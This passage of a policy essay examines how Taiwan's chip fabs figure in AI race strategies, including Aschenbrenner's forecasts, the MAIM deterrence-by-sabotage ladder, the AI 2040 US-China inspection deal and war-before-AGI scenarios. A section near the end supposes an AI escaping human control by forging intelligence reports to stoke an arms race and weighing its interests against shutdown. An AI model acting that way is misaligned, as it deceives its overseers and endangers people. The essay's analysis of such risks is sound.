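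*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on how the United States might run such a project securely, pays more attention to Taiwan, mostly as an espionage risk. If most AI chips are fabricated and packaged in Taiwan, Chinese agents could tamper with them along the way and plant "trojan horses" in the data centers of a national project. Moving the work to the United States would take years. Aschenbrenner thinks China is probably already stealing Nvidia's chip designs from the Taiwanese supply chain. If either is right, China has a reason to leave the factories running, because it would lose a useful source of intelligence if it attacked.

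### How China could keep up

Aschenbrenner thinks China can compete without Taiwan's fabs. Its plan would be to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

China can already make chips on a 7-nanometer process, the generation Nvidia used for its A100. In 2024 Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as an A100. Nvidia's H100 performed perhaps three times as well and cost $20,000 to $25,000. A dollar spent on Huawei's chip therefore bought between a third and a half as much computing as a dollar spent on an H100.

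He argues that China could afford this, because the cost of making chips is a small part of the cost of a data center. Suppose an American data center costs $100 billion. By his estimates, GPUs account for 50 to 60 percent of that, or at most $60 billion. Nvidia's profit margin is so large that making those GPUs, including memory and packaging, costs less than 20 percent of their price, or $12 billion. If all of this cost three times as much in China, the data center would cost at most $24 billion more. Fabricating the logic dies alone costs less than 5 percent of the GPUs' price, or $3 billion, so even a tenfold increase there would add at most $27 billion.

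China would find it harder to make enough chips than to pay for them. *The Free World Must Prevail* leaves open how many 7-nanometer chips China could produce. Aschenbrenner thought large-scale production within a few years was at least reasonably likely. He noted that Huawei's chips still used foreign high-bandwidth memory, and was puzzled that US rules allowed it. The US restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, six months after he published, so China now has to solve a supply problem that his estimate treated as minor.

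Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. China has a clear advantage in electricity, having added about as much generating capacity in the past decade as the United States has in total. His view that power is the tighter limit looks less secure now that Epoch AI expects a shortage of memory chips to last through 2027. Still, if he is right about the United States, losing some of Taiwan's chips would do less harm than their number suggests, because some of them would have had no power to run on.

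Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and thinks America's lead in them could soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he thinks security at American AI companies is so poor that China could easily steal that lead. He rejects the objection that the thieves would lack the practical knowledge to use what they had stolen, because Chinese engineers already know how to train large models and someone could explain the most important discoveries "in a one-hour call". China could also steal a finished model, as it does in *AI 2027*.

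If China can make enough chips at home, it has little need to capture TSMC, and a blockade would do far more damage to the United States than to China, though he doesn't draw this conclusion himself. The China he describes is therefore better placed to attempt a blockade than the China of *AI 2027*, which gets almost half of its new compute from smuggled and imported chips. But it is also less desperate, so it has less reason to try.

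### What the United States should offer China

*Situational Awareness* proposes building a lead of about two years and then negotiating. Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty would fail. Nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because both sides kept thousands of weapons, so a side that secretly built a few more would have gained little. If both had cut their arsenals almost to zero, a side that cheated could have gained a huge advantage. He thinks an AGI treaty would carry the same risk as near-total disarmament, because a few months of secret work might be decisive.

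*Situational Awareness* proposes offering China a deal once China can see that it will lose the race. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own AI. One purpose of the deal is to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western project.

The timing of Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is risky because Chinese leaders would have to learn that they were losing before they received an offer they could trust, and they would be most tempted to launch a preventive attack during that interval. They would also have to believe that a country with overwhelming power would keep its promise. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States gains that power and its leaders see no reason to offer anything. Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss what the deal would mean for Taiwan,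 although Beijing would surely ask whether "noninterference" covered it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, takes a similar view of what superintelligence could do but recommends a different policy. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They doubt that a rival would wait quietly while the United States built a decisive lead.

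*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack because both would be destroyed. If one country rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop the project, because the country could dominate them if it controlled the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. The rivals probably can stop it, because a huge data center is hard to hide and easy to damage. A government that understands this won't start, since it would expect to lose the project before it succeeded.

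Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of possible attacks:

1. Spies find out what a rival is building.
2. Insiders secretly tamper with a model's weights, its training data or the factories that make AI chips, while hackers spoil a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack a data center's cooling system or the power stations near it.
4. Armed forces strike data centers, though the three think this is probably unnecessary.
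5. The conflict spreads, with threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but sabotage is useful only if it happens before the rival succeeds. A threat of sabotage can therefore turn into a plan to attack. Hendrycks's summary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (superintelligence), stated that countries "may preventively sabotage" competing projects. In April 2025 a revised version of the paper changed this to "may threaten to sabotage". The new wording suits deterrence better, but the threat is credible only if the country is willing to carry it out.

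This can keep the peace only if governments know when a project has become dangerous enough to stop. Critics object that nobody knows how much computing power would start an intelligence explosion, or whether better algorithms alone could do it, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that countries agree on which projects count as destabilizing and let inspectors check on them, perhaps with help from AI.

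Sabotage might also be harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes. A developer can disconnect its data center from outside networks, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*. The best-known attack on an isolated system, the Stuxnet program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, took years of preparation and is hard to repeat once the victim is on guard. If hacking fails, the next step is a missile strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that countries build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a general war.

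### Are Taiwan's fabs targets?

*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses Taiwan mainly under a separate heading, competitiveness. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that governments that rely exclusively on Taiwan for their most important chips risk "crippling disruption if tensions escalate", so they want the United States to make AI chips at home. This advice doesn't depend on MAIM and would make sense even if the threat to Taiwan had nothing to do with AI.

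The ladder of attacks includes fabs only as places where insiders might secretly tamper with production. The open attacks are on data centers and their power and cooling. The three never propose that China bomb or blockade TSMC to stop an American project, or that the United States destroy the fabs.

Data centers are a better target than chip fabs for the deterrence strategy that *Superintelligence Strategy* calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is meant to keep a conflict limited. An attack on TSMC's fabs would leave an AI project running on the chips it already has. It would also widen the conflict by harming Taiwan, which is not racing to build superintelligence, along with phone makers, carmakers and countries that have no part in the race.

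If Chinese leaders could see that the United States was several years from superintelligence, they might consider putting pressure on Taiwan a safer way to slow it down than a missile strike on a data center in Virginia. The strike would be an attack on the soil of a nuclear-armed country. Taiwan is much closer to China, and a quarantine there would start below the threshold of war. *Superintelligence Strategy* allows for this on the top rung of its escalation ladder, where countries threaten other things that their rivals value, but it doesn't examine the Taiwan case.

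Two of the recommendations in *Superintelligence Strategy*, deterrence and domestic chip production, also conflict over Taiwan. Deterrence works best if each side can hurt the other's AI program, and China can now do so by threatening Taiwan. If the United States moved chip production home, China would lose that option and might rely more on threats against data centers in America. The move could make Taiwan safer, because an attack would do less to slow American AI, or less safe, because Americans would have less to lose if the island fell. Which effect is larger depends on how much chips influence each government's Taiwan policy, and the paper doesn't resolve that question.

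### Superpowers and AGI

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy institute, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. CNAS (2026) says the paper addresses how AGI would change competition between the United States and China, a question that has received much less attention than whether AGI will arrive.

Aschenbrenner argues that whoever builds superintelligence first wins. Stokes, according to CNAS, instead sets out ways AGI could strengthen or weaken either the United States or China. If AGI could weaken the country that builds it, or help it less than expected, a rival that was behind would have less reason to risk a war over Taiwan.

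Stokes still takes the possibility of a decisive Chinese breakthrough seriously. At an online event, he argued that the United States should prepare for scenarios in which it would have to take extreme measures to stop China from achieving AGI, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centers. He wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

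This is the American half of the MAIM ladder, and it closely resembles the plan the White House requests in *AI 2027*. It reverses the usual roles, with the United States launching the preventive attack. China would then have to decide how to retaliate, and Taiwan is an obvious place to do so because China's forces are strongest there and TSMC makes most of America's AI chips. A crisis over Taiwan could therefore begin with an American strike on a data center in China, a sequence *AI 2027* doesn't explore.

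CNAS (2026) made its case for Taiwan's importance in a separate opinion article, which it shared in May before President Trump met China's leader Xi Jinping. The article calls Taiwan "the factory floor for U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" and warns against treating the island as one more item to negotiate, alongside tariffs and rare earths. Stories about blockades tend to leave out the risk that the United States might bargain away some of its support for Taiwan in such negotiations, and that China might gain influence over the fabs without using force.

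### Does the argument create the race?

Critics accuse Aschenbrenner and similar writers of helping to create the race they describe. International relations scholars call this securitization, which means presenting something as a threat to national survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. If American officials believe that a few months' lead could decide who runs the world, they will hurry, restrict China's access to chips and spend less time on safety. Chinese officials will see this and conclude that they must hurry too.

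In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness*, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, replied that such a program would almost inevitably lead to an AI that nobody could control. He called it "scientific fraud" to suggest that people could almost certainly control AGI. According to an article in Lawfare, David Sacks, President Trump's "AI czar", has argued that neither the United States nor China "can take the risk" of letting the other gain a decisive advantage. The article argues that the race gives China an additional incentive to move against Taiwan.

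Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a crash American project would make the United States less secure, because China would notice it and try to sabotage it. Their alternative, MAIM, has a similar weakness. A government that takes it seriously has to prepare attacks on foreign data centers, and its rivals may not believe that the preparations are only for deterrence.

The charge is strongest if the beliefs behind the race are wrong. Kannegieter (2024) argued soon after *Situational Awareness* appeared that its prediction of AGI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. China also may not be racing for AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" but to put AI to use (Chan, 2026). If so, the United States may persuade China to pursue AGI by racing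 for it.

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that he is making a prediction. In *The Project* he calls his main claim "descriptive" because he thinks the US government will take over AGI development whether or not anyone likes it. He expects governments to react to what AI can do and how much money it makes. Once AI starts to automate software engineering and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, Chinese leaders will notice even if nobody publishes essays about it. Staying silent would then achieve nothing, and it would leave American officials less time to improve security and plan for a crisis.

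This is a good answer to the claim that he invented the race. It also fits Chan's testimony, because if Chinese policymakers still weren't aiming for AGI almost two years later, the essay can't have had much effect on their goals. But the same testimony counts against his forecast that China would make an all-out effort as AI advanced. It is also only slightly reassuring about Taiwan, because a government that doesn't want to build AGI can still fear what the United States would do with it.

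The reply is weaker for Taiwan than for the race as a whole. Aschenbrenner expects the overlap between AGI and a possible invasion to become more dangerous as more people take AGI seriously, and he wrote the essay to make more people do so. Even if they would have done so anyway, the essay would have brought the danger forward, which could matter a great deal because he thinks China will be ready to invade in 2027.

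## AI 2040 and other takeover stories: what they do with Taiwan

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. Under their deal, chip factories keep running, including TSMC's in Taiwan, and both countries help check where the chips go. China therefore gains some control over the factories that its hawks want to cut off in *AI 2027*.

*AI 2040*, announced in July 2026, is subtitled "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, "what we think should happen, not what will happen" (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Four of its six authors also worked on *AI 2027*. In the story, the two governments make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

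Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. In the story, America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. The authors can therefore decide that an American president offers China a deal, but they have to show why China would accept it and keep to it for eleven years. A crisis over Taiwan is one of the likelier ways for the deal to fail.

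### The race that the deal would replace

*AI 2040* forecasts that AI companies will build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. If the race continues, it forecasts that the winner won't have much of a lead and humans won't keep control. It estimates a 10 to 30 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, according to ITmedia's Japanese summary, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

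According to ITmedia's account of the plan, the race also makes war much more likely. As one country gets close to superintelligence, rivals that fear being dominated have a strong reason to launch cyberattacks, sabotage data centers or even start a conventional war before the leader can deploy its AI. Aschenbrenner worries about such preventive attacks, while *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of them as a deterrent. ITmedia's summary doesn't specify where a conventional war would start.

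*AI 2040* uses the same fear to explain why China would agree to a deal. Chinese leaders worry, as American ones do, that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and perhaps endangering everyone. They also think they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Alexander reports that the team spent more time on China's agreement than on almost anything else.

The more China expects to lose the AI race, the more reason it has both to sign a treaty and to launch a preventive attack. Which it chooses may depend on whether it gets a credible offer first. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China asks for a treaty and the American president refuses because he is winning. In *AI 2040*, the American president offers one. China's motives are much the same in both stories, which differ mainly in what the United States does.

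China might also not feel desperate. In a reply to a critic, posted under *AI 2040 Is it Actually a Deal*, one of the plan's authors considers that China might catch up, or might not realize what a gap of a few months could mean. Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers aren't pursuing AGI supports the second possibility. A China that didn't feel desperate would have less reason to attack Taiwan over AI, but also less reason to let American inspectors into its data centers.

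### Inspectors in Taiwan's fabs

The two countries don't trust each other, so the authors tried to design a deal that would protect each of them even if the other cheated as much as it could. It has three parts:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips.
2. They find out where all the existing chips are.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, called whitesites, which each side can inspect.

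Alexander thinks the first part is easy because few companies can design AI chips and few factories can make them. He names TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The two governments would tell all the designers and manufacturers to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. He compares this to existing restrictions on chip sales, except that China would help with the auditing.

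A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar argument in more detail. Its notes on *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* estimate that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips used in AI. Most AI chips are made with versions of its five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run. EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory also come from only a few suppliers. The notes conclude that inspectors could monitor this supply chain fairly easily and that a country would struggle to copy it in secret.

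The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan makes the island a tempting target, but it also makes a treaty practical. If two or three plants make most of the world's AI chips, a small team of inspectors can watch them, but a few missiles could also destroy them. Building more plants elsewhere, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, would make the supply less vulnerable to war but somewhat harder to monitor.

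This part of the plan leaves out Taiwan's government. Alexander writes that all the important companies and factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". That may fairly describe Washington's influence over TSMC's sales, but it is less convincing when Taiwan is asked to admit Chinese officials to its most valuable factories. Taiwan's leaders would worry that the auditors might pass manufacturing secrets to SMIC.

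They would also worry about the precedent. The deal in *AI 2040* would give China a say over Taiwan's most important export by agreement with the United States, whereas in a quarantine China would have to send its coast guard to inspect Taiwan's trade. Beijing could present the deal as proof that it already had authority over the island. Taiwan might prefer inspectors from a neutral body, and China might accept them if it cared more about the chips than about the symbolism.

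### What China gets, and what Washington gives up

*AI 2040* makes AI research public, lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and spreads computing power and robot production to other countries. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this gives China most of what would make a deal attractive: access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier.

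Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But if the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment enforced by technology. He objects that good inspections can't settle who should be ahead. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside.

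American officials' statements are less hostile to a tie than Friedman's argument suggests. Lawfare cites a former special adviser to President Biden who feared that China would have AGI and the United States would not. David Sacks likewise warned about one country gaining a decisive advantage over the other. A working deal would prevent both outcomes. The harder problem is that the United States is ahead, so it would have to give something up to accept a tie. Officials who expect to win would also have to admit that they might lose control of what they built.

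China could use Taiwan as leverage in the talks that *AI 2040* places in 2029. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that China might use a blockade, the seizure of outlying islands or other pressure to extract concessions without invading, and that the United States might loosen its export controls in return. In the 2029 talks, China could seek a larger share of the chips by threatening the chip supply or offering to leave Taiwan alone. It would then have created a Taiwan crisis to get a treaty that is supposed to make such a crisis less likely.

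If the talks went well, though, the deal would remove much of the AI-related motive for attacking Taiwan. The hawks' argument in *AI 2027*, that TSMC supplies most American AI chips, is weaker when both countries can see where those chips go and how they are used. It would be weaker still if Chinese companies could buy them too. The deal would not address China's other reasons for wanting Taiwan.

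### What would deter an attack

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that suggests each country could destroy the other's AI chips if the deal broke down. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the arrangement as a version of MAIM, the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed.

The inspections make this threat more believable than it is in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Critics of MAIM doubted that a government could tell when a rival's project had become dangerous. In *AI 2040*, AI research is fully transparent, so each government can see what the other's researchers are doing. Each also knows where nearly all of the other's chips are, and could use the inspectors' list of data centers to choose targets.

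However, the inspections might not work immediately. Alexander expects the technology for monitoring activity inside a data center to take one or two years to develop. If the governments started on it only after signing, each side could count the other's chips but couldn't tell what they were running until the technology was ready. Fear of a secret project would be hardest to calm during that period.

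The threat would also protect data centers better than it protects Taiwan. If China began a quarantine in 2033 but let the auditors stay in the fabs and the licensed chips leave, it would be coercing Taiwan without clearly breaking an agreement about AI. The United States would be very unlikely to destroy China's data centers in response, since China could then destroy America's. Scholars of nuclear weapons call a similar problem the stability–instability paradox, in which two countries that can't risk an all-out war may feel freer to start small ones.

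A blockade that stopped all exports would be harder to ignore, because it would end joint control of new chips. But the deal may not settle what should happen next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how governments would monitor computing power but has no procedures for making decisions. The plan's author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose. Beyond transparency and the threat to destroy compute, countries would "muddle through" and handle problems case by case, which the author still considers a significant improvement on the present. A blockade of Taiwan would presumably be one of those cases.

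An invasion of Taiwan could do the most damage to the deal. AI 2040 estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a government secretly using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That would leave enough time to finish the safety research, but only if almost all new chips go to licensed data centers.

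Captured fabs could change this quickly. In a rough calculation, if the world's stock of AI chips were doubling every year, chipmakers would add about 6 percent to it in the first month. A country that captured 60 percent of production and expelled the inspectors would gain about 3.5 percent of the world's stock in that month. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, as in *AI 2027*, the hidden 1.5 percent of its compute would be only 0.15 percent of the world's stock, less than a twentieth of one month's captured production.

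This assumes that the fabs survived and kept working, which is doubtful because Taiwan, the United States or ASML might easily disable them. If the fabs stopped, neither country would gain chips from Taiwan, and the balance would depend on how many each could make at home. Even so, a plan with a safety margin of 1.5 percent of existing chips depends heavily on nobody capturing the main source of new ones.

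### Keeping a deal for a decade

The deal is meant to be temporary. ITmedia describes a schedule that starts with a pause in developing new models in 2029, while existing ones stay in use. By 2030, most countries join a consortium that manages AI development. The consortium keeps AI at about the level of top human experts until the end of the 2030s, while researchers learn how to train AIs they can trust. From 2040, the consortium relaxes the limits and allows superintelligence.

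Alexander explains that going too slowly is also dangerous. Algorithms and chips keep improving, so it eventually becomes possible to train a dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide. Treaties also break down. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran, in his words, "barely made it two years".

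The AI agreement between the United States and China could collapse over Taiwan even if both governments still thought it was a good idea. New START is a worrying precedent. Russia suspended it in a dispute over Ukraine, which Russia had invaded and the United States was arming, and that dispute had little to do with the number of warheads on either side. If China attacked Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, the United States would probably arm the island and impose sanctions, and Chinese inspectors would find it difficult to keep visiting American data centers.

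*AI 2040* covers more than a decade of chip production, so Taiwan's chips matter for longer than they do in *AI 2027*. The consortium also tries to slow algorithmic progress so that most AI progress comes from adding compute. Progress from compute is easier to control because inspectors can count chips, but relying on it makes AI progress depend even more on the places that make the chips.

Taiwan's hold on the industry might not last the decade. By 2035 in the story, AI and robots do about 85 percent of the work, and the economy grows at around 100 percent a year. An economy growing that fast could probably build advanced fabs in many countries, and the plan calls for spreading production out anyway. Taiwan would become less important to AI, and its partners would have one less reason to defend it. The same robots could also build ships and drones for an invasion. The most dangerous years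 might therefore come in the mid-2030s, well after the race the deal was meant to stop.

### Could an AI start the crisis?

In takeover stories, an AI trying to escape human control might provoke a war or take advantage of one that people started, a possibility the strategy papers mostly leave out. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs on both sides stoke an arms race by warning of the other country's new weapons, but Taiwan plays no part in the plot.

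The same method would work well in the Taiwan Strait, where both militaries already operate at close range and watch for signs of an attack. An AI that analyzed satellite images for the Pentagon could exaggerate the number of landing ships in Chinese ports, and a Chinese system could misrepresent an American exercise. The existing quarrel would make the false reports easy to believe.

But such an AI would also have a reason to avoid a war over Taiwan, at least at first. If it still needed more chips to grow or build robots, a shutdown of the fabs would set it back a great deal. A threat of war that led governments to spend freely on data centers and drones would suit it better than the war itself. Its interests would change once it had enough chips or other factories to make them, and might change again if it learned that humans were about to shut it down. *AI 2027* has an arms race without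 a war, which fits this reasoning, though Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say this is why they left out a war over Taiwan.

*AI 2040* tries to prevent such manipulation by delaying the transfer of power. Governments consider giving AIs control of infrastructure and armed forces only after researchers have confirmed that the AIs are safe, around 2040. Public research would also make a plot harder to keep hidden. The limit on the AIs' abilities helps less, because human intelligence officers can already forge evidence, and an AI as good as the best of them could forge more of it, faster.

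### What a plot gains and loses without Taiwan

Takeover stories are mostly meant to show how people could lose control of AI, and a war over Taiwan would distract from that. It would also cut the supply of chips, which would slow AI progress and delay the takeover. And it could leave readers thinking that the danger came from China and would disappear if America won. *AI 2027* avoids these problems in its race ending, where Taiwan isn't mentioned after August 2027 and humanity dies without America and China ever fighting.

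The omission is also easier to defend in a story that lasts a few months than in one that lasts eleven years. The longer story depends on factories producing chips throughout, which requires either that Taiwan stay at peace or that other producers replace its output.

Leaving Taiwan out of a story also gives China fewer options than it has. China can steal a model, sign a treaty or keep losing, but it can't threaten the one part of the American supply chain near its coast. This makes Chinese leaders seem more passive than they might be and an American lead look safer. The omission also removes the Taiwanese, who might refuse inspectors, disable their own fabs or declare that a US-China deal doesn't bind them.

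*AI 2040* proposes a good test for such gaps. It argues that most AI policies fail "scenario scrutiny", meaning that anyone who tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds will discover problems its supporters hadn't noticed. It even repeats the comparison in *AI 2027* with the US military's war games over Taiwan. Applied to the deal in *AI 2040* itself, the test would require a chapter in which China blockades Taiwan in the early 2030s for long-standing reasons. The chapter would have to show who represents the fabs, whether the inspectors stay, and what the United States does when its main deterrent is destroying the computing power that both countries depend on.

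## Scenarios in which war over Taiwan comes before AGI

China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, so a war could start for reasons unrelated to AI and then change who builds AGI and when. Several writers have explored this order of events, some in reply to *AI 2027*. They published on blogs and forums, mainly LessWrong, where people discuss AI risk. They are not specialists in China or military affairs, and two of them say they lack expertise. Their texts are a poor guide to how a war would go, but they cover the possibility of a war before AGI, which better-known scenarios leave out.

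In those scenarios, the race usually causes the fighting, as it does in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025). In one of its two endings, the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects and China retaliates. After about a year, the sabotage grows into a war of drones and robots, which China wins.

### The engineers who destroy TSMC

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics, so superhuman AI doesn't arrive by the end of the decade. The word "optimistic" is partly a joke, since the story includes a depression and a war.

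The depression begins in 2025 with a global trade war, and many AI companies collapse. By early 2026 the United States gets few chips from Taiwan, and OpenBrain reuses old ones instead of ordering more, because no competitor is likely to overtake it soon. China relies on older and smuggled chips and can't keep up even with OpenBrain's slow growth.

In Yitz's scenario, China invades Taiwan in late 2026, a year or two earlier than it had always planned. The war is only partly independent of AI, because the race affects its timing and China seems to want the fabs as well as the island. Yitz mentions a Chinese plan for "short-term compute dominance" that fails when TSMC is lost.

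The United States makes some threats but stays out. It wants to avoid a war, and many of its politicians no longer care much about Taiwan now that the country imports so little from it. The trade war has left the United States with less to lose if the island falls. McKinney thought export controls had a similar effect on China.

In Yitz's story, the invasion is quick and mostly successful, but TSMC's engineers destroy their factory before China can take it. Yitz writes as if TSMC had only one factory, but it has several advanced fabs in Taiwan, as well as packaging plants. Destroying them all during a quick invasion would take more planning than the story describes. Disabling the EUV machines might be enough, if ASML and TSMC can do that as quickly as reported.

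Both countries then rush to build the world's largest foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies to sell. Even in the most optimistic projections, this takes more than four years. Plans for large plants in America and China already existed, but the depression had disrupted them, and the loss of TSMC sets both countries back further. Yitz doesn't explain exactly what they lack, but skilled people are a likely answer, because much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that only a few of them have.

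Without new chips, a company can train a larger model only by using more of its existing chips or running them longer. OpenBrain has the world's largest cluster, but it can't train a model more than about ten times larger than its current ones. The American president also limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use, to leave some for essential non-AI uses. China has no such limit and pools its resources. DeepCent trains its best model, A1, for more than 90 days on most of its servers, so it can't train a much larger model either.

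In the story, better algorithms could still make up for missing chips, since research suggests that AI could become about a hundred times more efficient before reaching theoretical limits. But progress slows, and the cost of compute only halves by the end of 2027. DeepCent had hoped that thousands of copies of A1 would do the work of thousands of researchers, but the copies think so much alike that they are worth only about ten extremely fast colleagues. They triple the speed of research, whereas the American AIs in *AI 2027* multiply it by 25 in August 2027.

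Yitz's delay therefore depends on this second assumption as much as on the war. A LessWrong commenter called it very questionable that copies of an AI couldn't learn to think differently from one another. If they could, DeepCent might get much of the hundredfold gain from the chips it already had, and destroying TSMC would cause a much shorter delay.

### The years after 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, objected that the story ends too soon. His group had invited readers to write alternative scenarios, and he considered this one the best so far, but not good enough. He agreed that a collapse in chip production could plausibly prevent AGI in 2027, but he wanted to know what happened in 2028 and 2029, at what point AGI eventually arrived, and how things ended for humanity.

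By late 2026 in the story, most people think AGI has already arrived, but many experts object that the systems can do only about a day's work before their performance deteriorates badly. Kokotajlo evidently uses "AGI" to mean something more capable.

His objection is strong because the shortage is temporary. Foundries begun in late 2026 would open in about 2031, and the United States and China would then each have a giant chip factory at home. American export controls would have much less effect on a China that could make its own advanced chips. Researchers would also have had several years to improve their algorithms, so AI might advance very quickly once the new chips arrived. Yitz stops just before the most dangerous part, when the paused race might restart on more equal terms.

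### A third war at the same time

*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, written while the United States was fighting in Iran, imagines a war over Taiwan joining the wars in Ukraine and Iran. It notes that Russia and China work together against the United States. American governments have long wanted to concentrate on Asia, but commitments in Europe and the Middle East keep preventing them. The war in Iran led the United States to move missile defenses from South Korea to the Gulf. If that war dragged on, China might see an opportunity, but an American victory could give the United States more control over Middle Eastern oil and therefore over China's supplies.

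In the outcome that prompted the post, Taiwan falls firmly under Chinese control, economic warfare bursts America's AI bubble, and China leads the world in AI by 2030 or earlier. The author poses the last two steps as a question but doesn't work them out. The post is a few paragraphs long and leaves out how the war starts, how it is fought and whether TSMC's fabs survive.

One commenter doubted that China would come out ahead. China is the world's most important industrial power and the United States is a major buyer of its goods, so if they stopped trading, the resulting crisis could slow AI development in both countries. Attacks on each other's power grids would slow it further, even if neither country used nuclear weapons against cities.

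The real war in Iran is a partial test of these scenarios. Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI* found that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made electricity significantly more expensive in much of Europe and Asia but not in the United States, which produces more natural gas than it uses. Chip fabs in East Asia depend on that electricity, so a distant war can raise the cost of making AI chips in Taiwan before anyone attacks the island. But American data centers were better protected from the energy shock than most of their foreign competitors, which doesn't fit a scenario in which the American AI industry suffers most.

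### Why war might come first

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes the most careful argument of this group. It argues that the chance of war is high enough for AI forecasters to take into account, without claiming that war is likely.

The post's premise is that most AI forecasts treat a war over Taiwan as a war about AI. In *AI 2027*, according to the post, Chinese leaders consider attacking only because America has more compute. In another scenario, China blockades Taiwan in 2034, but only after American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The AI Futures Project's overall AGI timeline forecasts don't mention a war. The criticism is fair but a little overstated. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China is preparing to invade "anyway", and Aschenbrenner thought the race might end during a world war. But neither *AI 2027* nor Aschenbrenner adjusts the date of AGI to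 allow for a war.

The author then argues that war could come before either government takes AGI seriously. China is building barges for landing troops, similar to the floating harbors the Allies used in Normandy, and practices landings with civilian ferries. Its exercises around Taiwan are now so frequent that it could quickly turn one into a blockade. Xi is in his seventies and may want to take the island in his lifetime. Chinese leaders may also expect slower growth and an aging population to weaken the country relative to the United States, which would give them a motive for a preventive attack even without AI.

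When the post appeared, traders on Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance of an invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The author thought 22 percent was a bit high and asked readers not to give much weight to a non-expert's probabilities. Sentinel, a forecasting team that publishes a newsletter on global risks, reports that in 2026 US intelligence agencies also thought China didn't currently plan to invade in 2027, though it intends to unify with Taiwan by 2049.

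The post originally claimed that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected AI to take off in the 2030s. Kokotajlo called this misleading, and the author changed it to say that some of them had median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s.

The argument still holds after the correction. Another commenter calculated from the forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland that neither gave more than a 27 percent chance of a fully automated coder, an earlier milestone than AGI, by January 2028. If the arrival of an automated coder and an invasion were independent, Manifold's 22 percent would imply at least a 16 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 with no automated coder yet. That is probably too high, given the intelligence assessment, but even half that chance would be hard for a forecaster to ignore.

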